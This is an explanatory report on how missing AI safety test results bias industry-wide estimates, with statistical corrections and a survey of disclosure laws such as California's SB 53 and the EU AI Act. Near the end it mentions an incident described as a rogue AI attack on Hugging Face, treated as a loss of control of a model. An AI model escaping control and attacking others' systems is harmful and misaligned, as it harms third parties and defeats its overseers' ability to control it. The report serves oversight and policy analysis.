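Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight weeks after the card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 upgrades. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 lists three areas that the company tested under its safety framework: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment (roughly, the model pursuing harmful aims of its own). The reader puts all three on the list for Opus 5, then adds cyberattacks as a fourth row because OpenAI's framework has a threshold for them.

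Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 begins its summary of the framework tests by stating that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. Someone who read only these lines could fill in the list as follows.

| Expected test | Reason to expect it | Mark so far |
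|---|---|---|
| High-stakes misalignment | Opus 4.8 card | Partly reported: a conclusion about Opus 5 itself |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.8 card | Explained, if Opus 5 is no more capable than Fable 5 in this area |
| Automated AI research | Opus 4.8 card | Explained, on the same condition |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI's framework | Explained, on the same condition |

These marks are provisional and tell the reader what to look for in the body of the card. The word "overall" needs the most attention, because a model can be weaker on average but stronger in one dangerous area. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the card, that the model matches Fable 5 on many tests and beats it on some. It is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. The comparison is therefore more reassuring for those two rows than for automated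 AI research. Opus 5 improved most at tasks such as writing software, a large part of AI research, so a reader most needs a result for Opus 5 itself in that row.

The model used for comparison has also changed. In May, Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with its "most capable model". In July, it compared Opus 5 with its "most capable general-access model", Fable 5. Fable 5 has a sibling with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, so it matters whether Fable 5's safeguards were on during the tests. If they were, Fable 5 may have scored low on biology because it refused to answer, and a similar score for Opus 5 would be weak evidence of what Opus 5 knows.

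Nothing in the two summaries suggests that Anthropic left out a bad result. The comparison may be a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests, if the results for Fable 5 cover what those tests would measure.

### When publishing a result could help an attacker

Developers can reply that some omissions protect the public. A detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen might help someone design one. Kale and colleagues, writing about child sexual abuse material (CSAM), point out that offenders can also use model cards to find the models with the weakest safeguards. The law restricts testing for this risk too, since deliberately generating CSAM is illegal in the United States. Some developers test harmless stand-ins instead, and others avoid such tests altogether.

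These are good reasons to withhold prompts, methods and model answers, but they rarely justify hiding that a test took place. A developer can usually publish the area it tested, the model version, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the result crossed its threshold. Bowen and colleagues propose this threshold reporting as a minimum, with detailed methods and results going to government bodies that can verify them. A developer that cannot legally run a test can say so and describe the stand-in it used.

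When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed an alarming result without revealing any particular security flaw. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

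Disclosing a weak safeguard is riskier because, even without details, a report that a model fails to block certain requests can attract people who want to make them. A developer could report the failure privately to the authorities, fix it, and then publish the failure and the date of the fix. If it has released the model's weights, it can't fix the copies that people have downloaded, so the case for withholding the details is stronger and lasts longer.

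When a developer says a result is too dangerous to publish, readers can check whether it published the same kind of result when the news was good. A developer that published exact biology scores while its models scored low, then stopped when they scored high, needs to explain why publishing the high scores would be dangerous. A score on a known benchmark doesn't give an attacker a method, although it may show which model to try.

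## Correcting an industry-wide estimate for the missing reports

An industry-wide estimate has to cover the developers that published nothing. The reader can first work out how much the missing reports could change the estimate, then add assumptions about those reports one at a time.

### Bounds that assume nothing

A reader can calculate the industry average twice, first assuming the worst possible result for every missing report and then the best. The true average must lie between these two values, which statisticians call bounds, no matter why the reports are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the approach to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski.

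The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is a good worked example because Wan and colleagues contacted a known number of developers (23). One of its 100 indicators asks whether a developer tested its main model for risks before release and published the results at release. Of the seven developers that submitted reports, three did this: AI21 Labs, IBM and OpenAI. If none of the other 16 did, the overall share is 3/23, or 13%. If all 16 did, it is 19/23, or 83%. Wan and colleagues also scored six of the other 16 from public documents, and only Anthropic met the indicator. With ten developers still unknown, the range narrows to between 4/23 (17%) and 14/23 (61%).

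For a percentage, the width of the range equals the share of developers with no result, which is 70 points for the first range and 43 for the second. Only information or assumptions about the developers that didn't publish can narrow it, so more detail about those that did won't help.

The paper is inconsistent about how many developers went unscored, but this hardly matters here. If the nine it names were the only ones missing, the range would be 18% to 59%.

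It matters much more that the indicator measures publication. The nine scored developers that did not meet it may have tested for risks and kept the results private, or published them later, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. The share of the 23 developers that tested for risks before release could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 100%. The indicator also doesn't record how well a model did on the tests, so it can't be used to estimate how many models are safe.

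The method also works for the average score, because the index's scores can only range from 0 to 100. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms the scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) confirms Meta's. The 13 known scores add up to 529, so the average for all 23 developers would be 23 (529/23) if the other ten all scored 0, and about 66 (1,529/23) if they all scored 100.

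| Scores used | Developers scored | Their average | Range for all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted reports only | 7 | 54 | 16 to 86 |
| Submitted reports and public documents | 13 | 41 | 23 to 66 |

The uncertainty in these ranges comes entirely from the ten developers that have no score. The ranges differ from a pollster's margin of error, which allows for chance in random sampling and shrinks as the sample grows, because the 23 developers were not drawn at random from a larger group. Generalising from the 23 to all AI developers would add further uncertainty.

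Bounds can also show when missing reports leave a trend in doubt. In 2024, the index's researchers contacted 19 developers and scored the 14 that submitted reports, with an average of 58. The average for all 19 could have been from 43 to 69. That range overlaps with the 2025 range of 23 to 66, so the scores alone cannot establish that openness fell among the developers contacted, even before allowing for the new indicators and the different companies. The fall among the nine companies with scores in both years is better evidence of a decline, but only for those nine.

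This result is typical. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on a treatment effect often include zero. It also recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were often very conservative. His complaint is fair if a decision cannot wait for better evidence, but the bounds still show how much of any narrower estimate comes from assumptions.

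### Adding assumptions one at a time

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. Readers who disagree with an assumption can then use the wider range from before it was added. For the transparency index, the only unknown is the average score of the ten unscored developers.

| Assumption about the ten | Their average | Average for all 23 |
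|---|---|---|
| They all disclose nothing | 0 | 23 |
| They match the lowest score in the index | 14 | 29 |
| They resemble the six scored from public documents | 25 | 34 |
| They resemble all 13 scored developers | 41 | 41 |
| They resemble the seven that submitted reports | 54 | 47 |
| They all get full marks | 100 | 66 |

Working through a table like this is called sensitivity analysis. Every ten points added to the unscored developers' average raises the result by 4.3 points. If we assume only that the ten unscored developers are no more open, on average, than the seven submitters, the result can't be above 47, which nearly halves the range. Most evidence from other industries supports an assumption in this direction when reports reveal performance.

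The third row is the natural choice for a single figure, because the six also declined to submit a report. But Wan and colleagues chose those six for their importance, so they may not represent the ten, which include companies as different as Apple, Adobe and Baidu. Two of the ten also appeared in the 2023 edition, when the researchers scored every company from public information. Stability AI was well above that year's average of 37, and Cohere was close to it. If both would have scored 41 in 2025 and the other eight 25, the estimate for all 23 would rise only from 34 to 35. Old scores are also a weak guide to later ones. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025.

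The figure of 25 may also be too high, because two of the six, Anthropic and DeepSeek, responded to their draft scores, and responding tended to raise a company's score. The ten had no draft scores to correct. The figure of 34 is therefore best read as a guess at what the index's average would have been if the researchers had also scored the other ten from public documents. The ten would probably have scored higher if they had written their own reports.

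Sometimes it is easier to start from a conclusion and work out what would make it false. One such conclusion is that fewer than half of the 23 developers published risk tests at release. Four of the 13 scored developers did, so the conclusion would be false only if at least eight of the ten unscored developers did too. Only one of the six developers scored from public documents did, so the conclusion looks fairly safe. The average score for all 23 could reach 50 only if the ten unscored developers averaged 62, and just three of the 13 scored developers exceeded that.

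The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index provides a rough check on this kind of correction, because its reviewers also graded companies that did not answer its survey. The five companies that answered average 1.83, which would be our industry-wide estimate if we had only their grades. On the transparency index, companies that did not submit reports scored 46% as much as those that did. Applying this ratio to the four companies that did not answer the survey gives them an estimated average of 0.84 and gives all nine an average of 1.39. The actual average for all nine is 1.27, so the correction removes about four fifths of the error.

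The success may not carry over to other measures, because staying silent directly lowers a company's score on both indexes. Companies also dispute whether the grades measure what matters. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the institute's framework did not suit how it develops models.

Knowing why some reports are missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applied this idea to HIV rates in Malawi. Some people's HIV status was missing because of careless data collection or because they had moved away. The researchers assumed that these reasons were unrelated to infection, but made no such assumption about the other missing results.

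Suppose a reader learned that three of the ten unscored developers had never received the invitation. If that had nothing to do with how open they were, the reader could leave them out and calculate bounds for the other 20, which would narrow the range from 23–66 to 26–61. A developer's claim that its team was too busy doesn't justify leaving that developer out, because a company that puts little value on openness will also assign fewer people to it.

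### Weighting by the chance of publishing

If small developers publish less often than large ones, they are underrepresented in the published reports. Weighting corrects this by counting each report from a small developer more heavily. The weight is 1 divided by the chance that a developer of that kind publishes. If one in five small developers publishes, each published report from a small developer counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar developers that did not publish.

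In the hypothetical industry of 20 developers, ten published, and nine of those ten complied with the safety standard. Suppose half of the 20 are large and half are small.

| | Developers | Published | Published and comply | Weight of each report | Estimated number complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 8 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Small | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The weighted estimate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The published reports alone gave 90% and the true rate is 60%, so weighting removes half of the error. The other half remains because weighting assumes that silent developers comply as often as publishing developers of the same size. Under that assumption, six of the ten silent developers comply (both large ones and four of the eight small ones), but only three actually do.

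Weighting would have given the right answer if size had fully explained which developers published nothing. Other traits, such as age or country, can help if the reader knows them for every developer. But no list of observable traits will be enough if developers decide whether to publish after seeing their results. Statisticians call such reports missing not at random. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that in this situation nobody can generally determine from the data how likely each kind of result was to go missing, because the missing results can't be observed. Without those probabilities, the reader can't calculate the correct weights.

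The estimate also depends heavily on each report when few developers in a group publish. In the table, one small developer's failing report counts for five developers. If that developer had not published, the only remaining report from a small developer would have counted for ten, and the estimate would have risen from 75% to 100%.

Some groups of developers have no reports to weight. Wan and colleagues contacted at least five Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu AI and 01.AI), and none of them submitted a report. Weighting the reports from American companies and Israel's AI21 Labs can fill that gap only if the reader assumes that a developer's country makes no difference.

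### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a method for cases where unmeasured factors affect both who appears in the data and what the data show. For safety reports, it would use two equations:

a developer publishes if *a* + *bZ* + *u* is above zero

safety score = *c* + *dX* + *e*, which outsiders see only if the developer publishes

*X* stands for measured traits that affect safety, such as the size of the safety team, and *Z* for measured traits that affect publishing. *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are numbers to estimate. *u* covers everything unmeasured that makes a developer more willing to publish, and *e* covers everything unmeasured that makes it safer. If developers with good private test results are more willing to publish, *u* and *e* tend to be high together, and the developers that publish are safer than you would predict from their measured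 traits.

The model works out how much safer from each developer's chance of publishing. If *u* and *e* follow bell curves, the average *e* among publishers is

correlation between *u* and *e* × spread of *e* × λ

where λ (lambda) is a number that depends only on the chance of publishing. It is 0.2 for a developer that had a 90% chance and about 1.2 for one that had a 30% chance. A developer that publishes against the odds probably had a strong unmeasured reason to, and good results could be that reason. Suppose that the correlation is 0.5 and that the spread, measured as a standard deviation, is 10 points. The model then expects the unlikely publisher to score about six points above otherwise similar developers, and the likely one about one point above.

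The analyst estimates the first equation from all developers, calculates λ for each one that published, and adds λ to the second equation as an extra trait. The estimated effect of λ shows how strongly publishing and safety are linked. The analyst can then remove that effect and predict scores for every developer, including those that published nothing.

To separate the effect of λ from the effects of the other traits, the analyst needs developers that are alike in everything relevant to safety but differ in their chance of publishing. *Z* should therefore include at least one factor that affects publishing but not safety. Company size is unsuitable because larger companies can also afford more safety work. A law that requires publication may also be unsuitable, because it could improve safety too. A reminder letter sent to a random half of the developers would qualify if it persuaded enough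 of them to publish.

Without such a factor, λ is only a curved function of traits already in the second equation, so the correction depends on the assumption about bell curves. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in the journal Criminology that used some form of Heckman's method, often to study the length of prison sentences, which is known only for offenders who went to prison. Only four used a factor that might qualify. Many of the 25 also made technical errors, such as using the wrong type of equation in one step.

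Bushway and colleagues include applying the two-step method to yes-or-no outcomes among the misuses they describe, which would include using it to estimate whether a developer complies. They mention the bivariate probit as an alternative for such outcomes, but researchers cannot estimate it without a factor that affects only selection. Toomet and Henningsen's software for fitting these models comes with simulated examples that show what goes wrong without such a factor.

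Some twenty developers are far too few to estimate both equations. In the transparency index, the first equation would have to distinguish the seven developers that submitted reports from the 16 that did not. The second would use only the scores of those seven, which range from 31 to 95. With a constant, two traits and λ, that means estimating four numbers from seven scores, and IBM's 95 could determine the result almost by itself. Adding the six scores from public documents would not solve the problem, because the researchers selected those companies by a different process.

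A small group also makes it harder to separate the effect of λ from the effects of the other traits. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, strongly recommends checking for overlap between them before choosing a method. If the overlap is serious, he finds that an ordinary regression on the observed cases is the most robust of the simple options. For safety reports, that means using the published results without correcting for unmeasured reasons. The analyst could instead try several values for the correlation between *u* and *e* and report how the estimate changes, as another form of sensitivity analysis.

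### Following up a random sample of silent developers

The most useful correction is to get results from a few of the developers that publish no reports, chosen at random. *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz 2004, excerpted from their 1946 article) advocates this method for postal surveys, mainly to reduce bias. Survey organisations have used it ever since. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, gives the American Community Survey as an example. The US Census Bureau posts questionnaires, telephones households that do not reply, and then selects a subsample of those that still have not answered.

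Suppose an investigator samples four of the ten silent developers in the industry of 20 and obtains their full test results. One of the four complies. Each of the four represents 2.5 silent developers, so the investigator estimates that 2.5 of the ten comply. Adding the nine compliant developers that published gives 11.5 out of 20, or 57.5%, close to the true rate of 60%.

The investigator could have drawn a less lucky sample. Three of the ten silent developers comply, so a sample of four could include anywhere from none to all three of them.

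| Compliant developers among the four drawn | Chance of this draw | Estimate for all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 3% | 82.5% |

The estimates average exactly 60% over all possible draws, and even the worst is closer to the truth than the 90% in the published reports. The investigator does not need to know why anyone stayed silent. Someone who doubts that the draw was fair can use bounds instead. The four additional results narrow the possible range for the true rate from 45%–95% to 50%–80%.

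A selection model applied to the same industry would add no new facts about the developers that published no reports, which is the main reason to fund follow-up before modelling. Following up with four developers instead of all ten also leaves more time for each.

The transparency index shows how much choosing developers at random can narrow an estimate. Wan and colleagues scored six of the 16 developers that had not submitted reports, picking them for their importance. Suppose they had instead drawn the six at random, which would have taken no more work, and found the same scores. The estimate for all 23 developers would still be 34, but it would no longer depend on a guess that the other ten were similar. Standard sampling formulas would give a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the range would be roughly 27 to 41 instead of 23 to 66. With so few scores, that margin is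 approximate.

Their choice was reasonable because many readers want to know about xAI and DeepSeek in particular. An index could serve both purposes by scoring all of the most important silent developers and a small random sample of the rest. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, discuss a similar division in business surveys, where large firms get more costly follow-up and a random subsample could limit the effort spent on small ones. They argue that small firms in effect opt in to such surveys, and that a random subsample would let the organisers once again use accepted quality measures such as sampling error.

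Follow-up fails if the chosen developers also refuse to provide results. A regulator may be able to demand them, and an outside laboratory can test a public model without asking. For anything else, the investigator needs the developer's cooperation. Replacing a developer that refuses with a willing one would bring the original bias back, so the developer that refuses should stay in the sample as a missing result. If one of the four refuses, one is found to comply and two are found not to, the estimate becomes a range from 57.5% to 70%, depending on whether the one that refused would have complied.

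### When many results measure the same thing

Medical researchers often have dozens of trials of one treatment and suspect that others went unpublished. They have developed ways to look for signs of the missing trials in the pattern of published results. The same techniques could help with AI safety if, for example, 60 teams had each measured how much the same safeguard reduces harmful answers.

The simplest technique is a funnel plot, which shows each result as a point, with the measured effect on the horizontal axis and the precision of the test on the vertical axis. Large tests are precise, so their results cluster around the true effect near the top. Results from small tests scatter widely on both sides lower down, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If teams with small tests published only when the safeguard seemed to work, one of the bottom corners would be nearly empty.

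An empty corner can have other causes. Small teams may have tested weaker models, on which the safeguard really works better. With fewer than about ten results, the pattern also can't be distinguished from chance.

Analysts use selection models for publication bias to estimate how many results went unpublished. One version relies on the conventional cut-off for statistical significance. Without selective publication, about as many results should fall just short of the cut-off as just past it. If 30 published results just pass and only ten just miss, the analyst can infer that teams publish misses about a third as often as passes, and count each published miss three times. This corrects the estimate only if the chance of publishing depends on the cut-off in the way the model assumes.

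These techniques suit the antidepressant trials quite well, because there were 74 trials and they measured similar outcomes. They rarely suit system cards, because developers run different tests. When developers use the same benchmark, their models all answer the same questions, so precision hardly varies and the results don't form a funnel when plotted. Even if ten developers published nothing, the plot would show no visible gap. The techniques are more promising for independent research on a single question, such as how often a type of jailbreak succeeds.

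### Choosing a method and reporting the result

| Data at hand | Method | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full list of developers and the published results | Bounds | The published results are correct and the scale has fixed ends | The range is too wide to settle the question |
| Some evidence of how silent developers differ | Sensitivity analysis | The values tried include the true one | The analyst tries only convenient values |
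| Traits of every developer, and published reports from each kind | Weighting | Silent developers resemble publishers with the same traits | Developers stay silent because of their results |
| A large group, and a factor that affects publishing but not safety | Heckman's model | The factor has no effect on safety, and unmeasured influences follow bell curves | The factor also affects safety, or the group is too small |
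| The power or means to get results from any silent developer | Random follow-up | The developers drawn provide results | Some of them refuse |
| Dozens of results on one question, with varying precision | Funnel plot or publication-bias model | Publication depends on the result in a regular way | Small tests differ from large ones for other reasons |

For most groups of AI developers, the first two rows are all that the public data allow, and follow-up is the best way to improve on them. Whichever method the reader uses, the corrected figure should appear together with the size of the group, the number of missing results, the assumption behind the figure and the bounds without it. For the transparency index, one sentence can hold all of this:

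> The 23 developers contacted in 2025 have an estimated average transparency score of 34 out of 100. This estimate assumes that the ten developers without a score resemble the six that researchers scored from public documents. Without that assumption, the average could be anywhere from 23 to 66.

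## Writing reporting rules that leave less room for silence

Estimating an industry's compliance would take less guesswork if fewer reports were missing. The organiser of an index can persuade some silent developers to report, and a government can compel more, but each measure addresses only some of the reasons developers don't report. For instance, a shorter reporting form helps a startup with no spare staff, but it won't persuade a company that is hiding a failed test.

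| Remedy | Reason for silence it addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of who did not answer | The developer expects nobody to notice | Almost none | Readers ignore the list |
| Comply or explain | It has a harmless reason but has not given it, or is hiding behind one | A short statement | Everyone gives the same vague reason |
| Registering tests in advance | It can pretend that a failed test never took place | Less freedom to change a test | It runs the test in private first |
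| Confidential reports to government | Publishing would help attackers or rivals | Officials who can read and protect the reports | The public learns nothing |
| Protection for those who report | It expects employees to keep quiet | Some mistaken alarms | The law covers too few people |
| Outside assessors who can publish | It has not made the assessment, or controls what outsiders learn | Fees, staff time and the risk of leaks | It picks a lenient assessor |
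| Legal duty to publish | It failed, or fears being the only one to admit a problem | Enforcement and paperwork | Nobody enforces the duty, or the reports are empty |

### Asking silent developers for a reason

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a developer must publish a report or explain why it has not. Suppose the hypothetical industry of 20 developers adopts such a rule, and no developer changes its decision about publishing. Three of the ten silent developers can support their reasons, for example by naming a government that holds the full report. The other seven mention "commercial sensitivity" or do not answer.

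| | Comply | Do not comply | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a report | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Silent, with a reason that checks out | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Silent, with a vague reason or none | 1 | 6 | 86% |

Before the rule, a reader could say only that each silent developer had a 70% chance of failing. Now a reason that checks out lowers that chance to 33%, below the 40% for a developer picked at random. A vague reason makes the odds of failure nine times those of a developer picked at random. The one compliant developer in the bottom row also has a stronger incentive to publish, because readers now group it with six developers that fail.

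These gains disappear if nobody checks the reasons. Developers with good reasons would not need to document them, all ten could say "commercial sensitivity", and the chance would return to 70%. Since the 1990s, British listed companies have had to follow a corporate governance code or explain why they do not. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) found that compliance with the code increased, but that companies departing from it often gave standard explanations. A rule for AI developers could instead require facts, such as whether the developer ran the test and who holds the result.

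California's SB 53 already applies this idea to redactions. A developer may remove material from a published document for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Registering tests before the results are known

If a developer has to register its tests in advance, readers know which results to expect. The best evidence on registration comes from medicine, where leading journals have refused to publish unregistered trials since 2005. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the government's trial registry opened, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit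 on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Treatments and trial methods also changed over those decades, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

Researchers do not always keep to what they registered. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues checked 323 published trials. For fewer than half, researchers had registered a clear main measure before the trial ended. Even among those, 31% showed some discrepancy between the registered and published main measures. Journal editors could have caught these changes by comparing the article with the registry.

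An AI developer would register the abilities it plans to test, how it will test them and the threshold for each. But it could easily run the tests in private first and then register only those the model had passed. A drug company would find it much harder to run a trial with hundreds of patients in secret. Requiring developers to register tests before a model finishes training would make it harder to select tests this way, although developers could still get some idea of the results by testing unfinished versions.

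Registration can also make it harder to improve a test after seeing how a model responds to it, as testers often do. The registry could allow changes as long as it keeps the original entry and records the date and reason for each change. If the list of registered tests would help attackers, a regulator could keep it private until the model's release.

### Confidential reports and the aviation example

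In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if no crime or accident was involved.

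NASA has received well over a million reports and uses them to warn the FAA and others about hazards. It is hard to say how many crashes this has prevented, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons.

NASA warns that its counts cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. Suppose two airports each have 100 near misses, and pilots report 40 at the first and 10 at the second. The first airport looks four times as dangerous, although the airports differ only in how willing pilots are to report. The counts show only that there were at least 40 near misses at the first airport and at least 10 at the second.

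If every developer has to report, a regulator can correct the industry average without naming anyone. In the industry of 20 developers, it could collect all the results in confidence and announce that 12 comply, so the public would learn the true rate of 60%. If developers could choose whether to report to the regulator, its figures could be as biased as the published ones.

California has part of such a system. Large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the serious incidents it has reviewed, but the law doesn't require a similar summary of test results.

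### Employees and outside assessors

A developer can hide a bad result only if its employees keep quiet. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who finds a hidden result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of lawbreaking, but hiding a result may not be illegal.

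Developers have less control over what outsiders learn when assessors can publish their findings without the developer's approval. Charnock and colleagues propose that the assessor also state whether any redaction matters to the report's conclusions. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers, but warn that employees may also censor themselves.

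Assessors may be lenient towards a company that chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

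An honest audit is of little use if the standard is weak. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the framework it published for SB 53, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. She points to financial auditing as an alternative. In the United States, a nonprofit board writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies do not write the rules that auditors check them against.

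### A legal duty to publish

A developer can keep a failed test private by declining to join voluntary reporting schemes, but a legal duty to publish would make that unlawful. US law on reporting drug trials shows how much such a duty achieves when regulators rarely enforce it. Since 2007, the law has required results from many trials to be posted on a public registry, generally within a year of the trial finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any at the time of the study.

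Such a law would be easier to enforce on AI developers. Only a few dozen companies train the most capable models, so an official could contact every one that missed a deadline. Checking whether a report contains what the law requires is harder, and most disputes so far have been about this.

### What the law requires, and whom it misses

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that others can monitor and enforce. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later modifications. All of these developers must publish basic facts about their models, such as intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize their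 catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report for each new model. Smaller developers can therefore remain silent about risk without breaking the law.

California's SB 53 leaves out some stricter requirements from SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these include annual third-party audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 generally allows 15 days to report an incident.

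Two other states have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits are annual and start in 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote the law's requirement that each large developer "retain a third party", which suggests developers will choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat normally did.

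These state laws could also be short-lived. Gallagher writes that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

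Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission has said that such a company may face more requests for information. Meta's refusal is therefore weak evidence about its safety practices, though Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

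Signing does not guarantee a public report either. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission, but they have to publish summaries only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce risks. Mistral, which had published no safety framework by June 2026, may have sent one to the Commission.

The newest scheme is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), so a developer can decline to sign it, or sign and then break it, without legal penalty.

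| Rule | Binding? | What the public gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Frameworks and risk summaries from large developers | Smaller developers, and incidents below a high threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 2027 | Frameworks from large developers | Independent checks |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Frameworks from large developers | Developers retain their own auditors |
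| EU AI Act and Code | The Act is, but signing the Code is optional | Summaries in some cases | Most reports stay with the Commission |
| White House accord | No | Depends on the signatories | Anyone who does not sign |

### Alleged breaches

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the main evidence. In the framework it published in May to comply with the law, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

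OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. Outsiders noticed the gap only because OpenAI had said in advance what it would assess, so a developer that wants to avoid such accusations could promise less.

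OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the same attack was reportable in the EU, but that future attacks may not be. The number of incidents reported under either law would therefore depend heavily on how that law defines an incident.

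In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A company that has just had to disclose an embarrassing incident has a reason to want its rivals to disclose theirs. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review on 18 September and gave experts two months to report. The proposals include adding loss of control to the definition of a critical incident, placing independent verifiers inside companies and having them check the companies' reports (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026).

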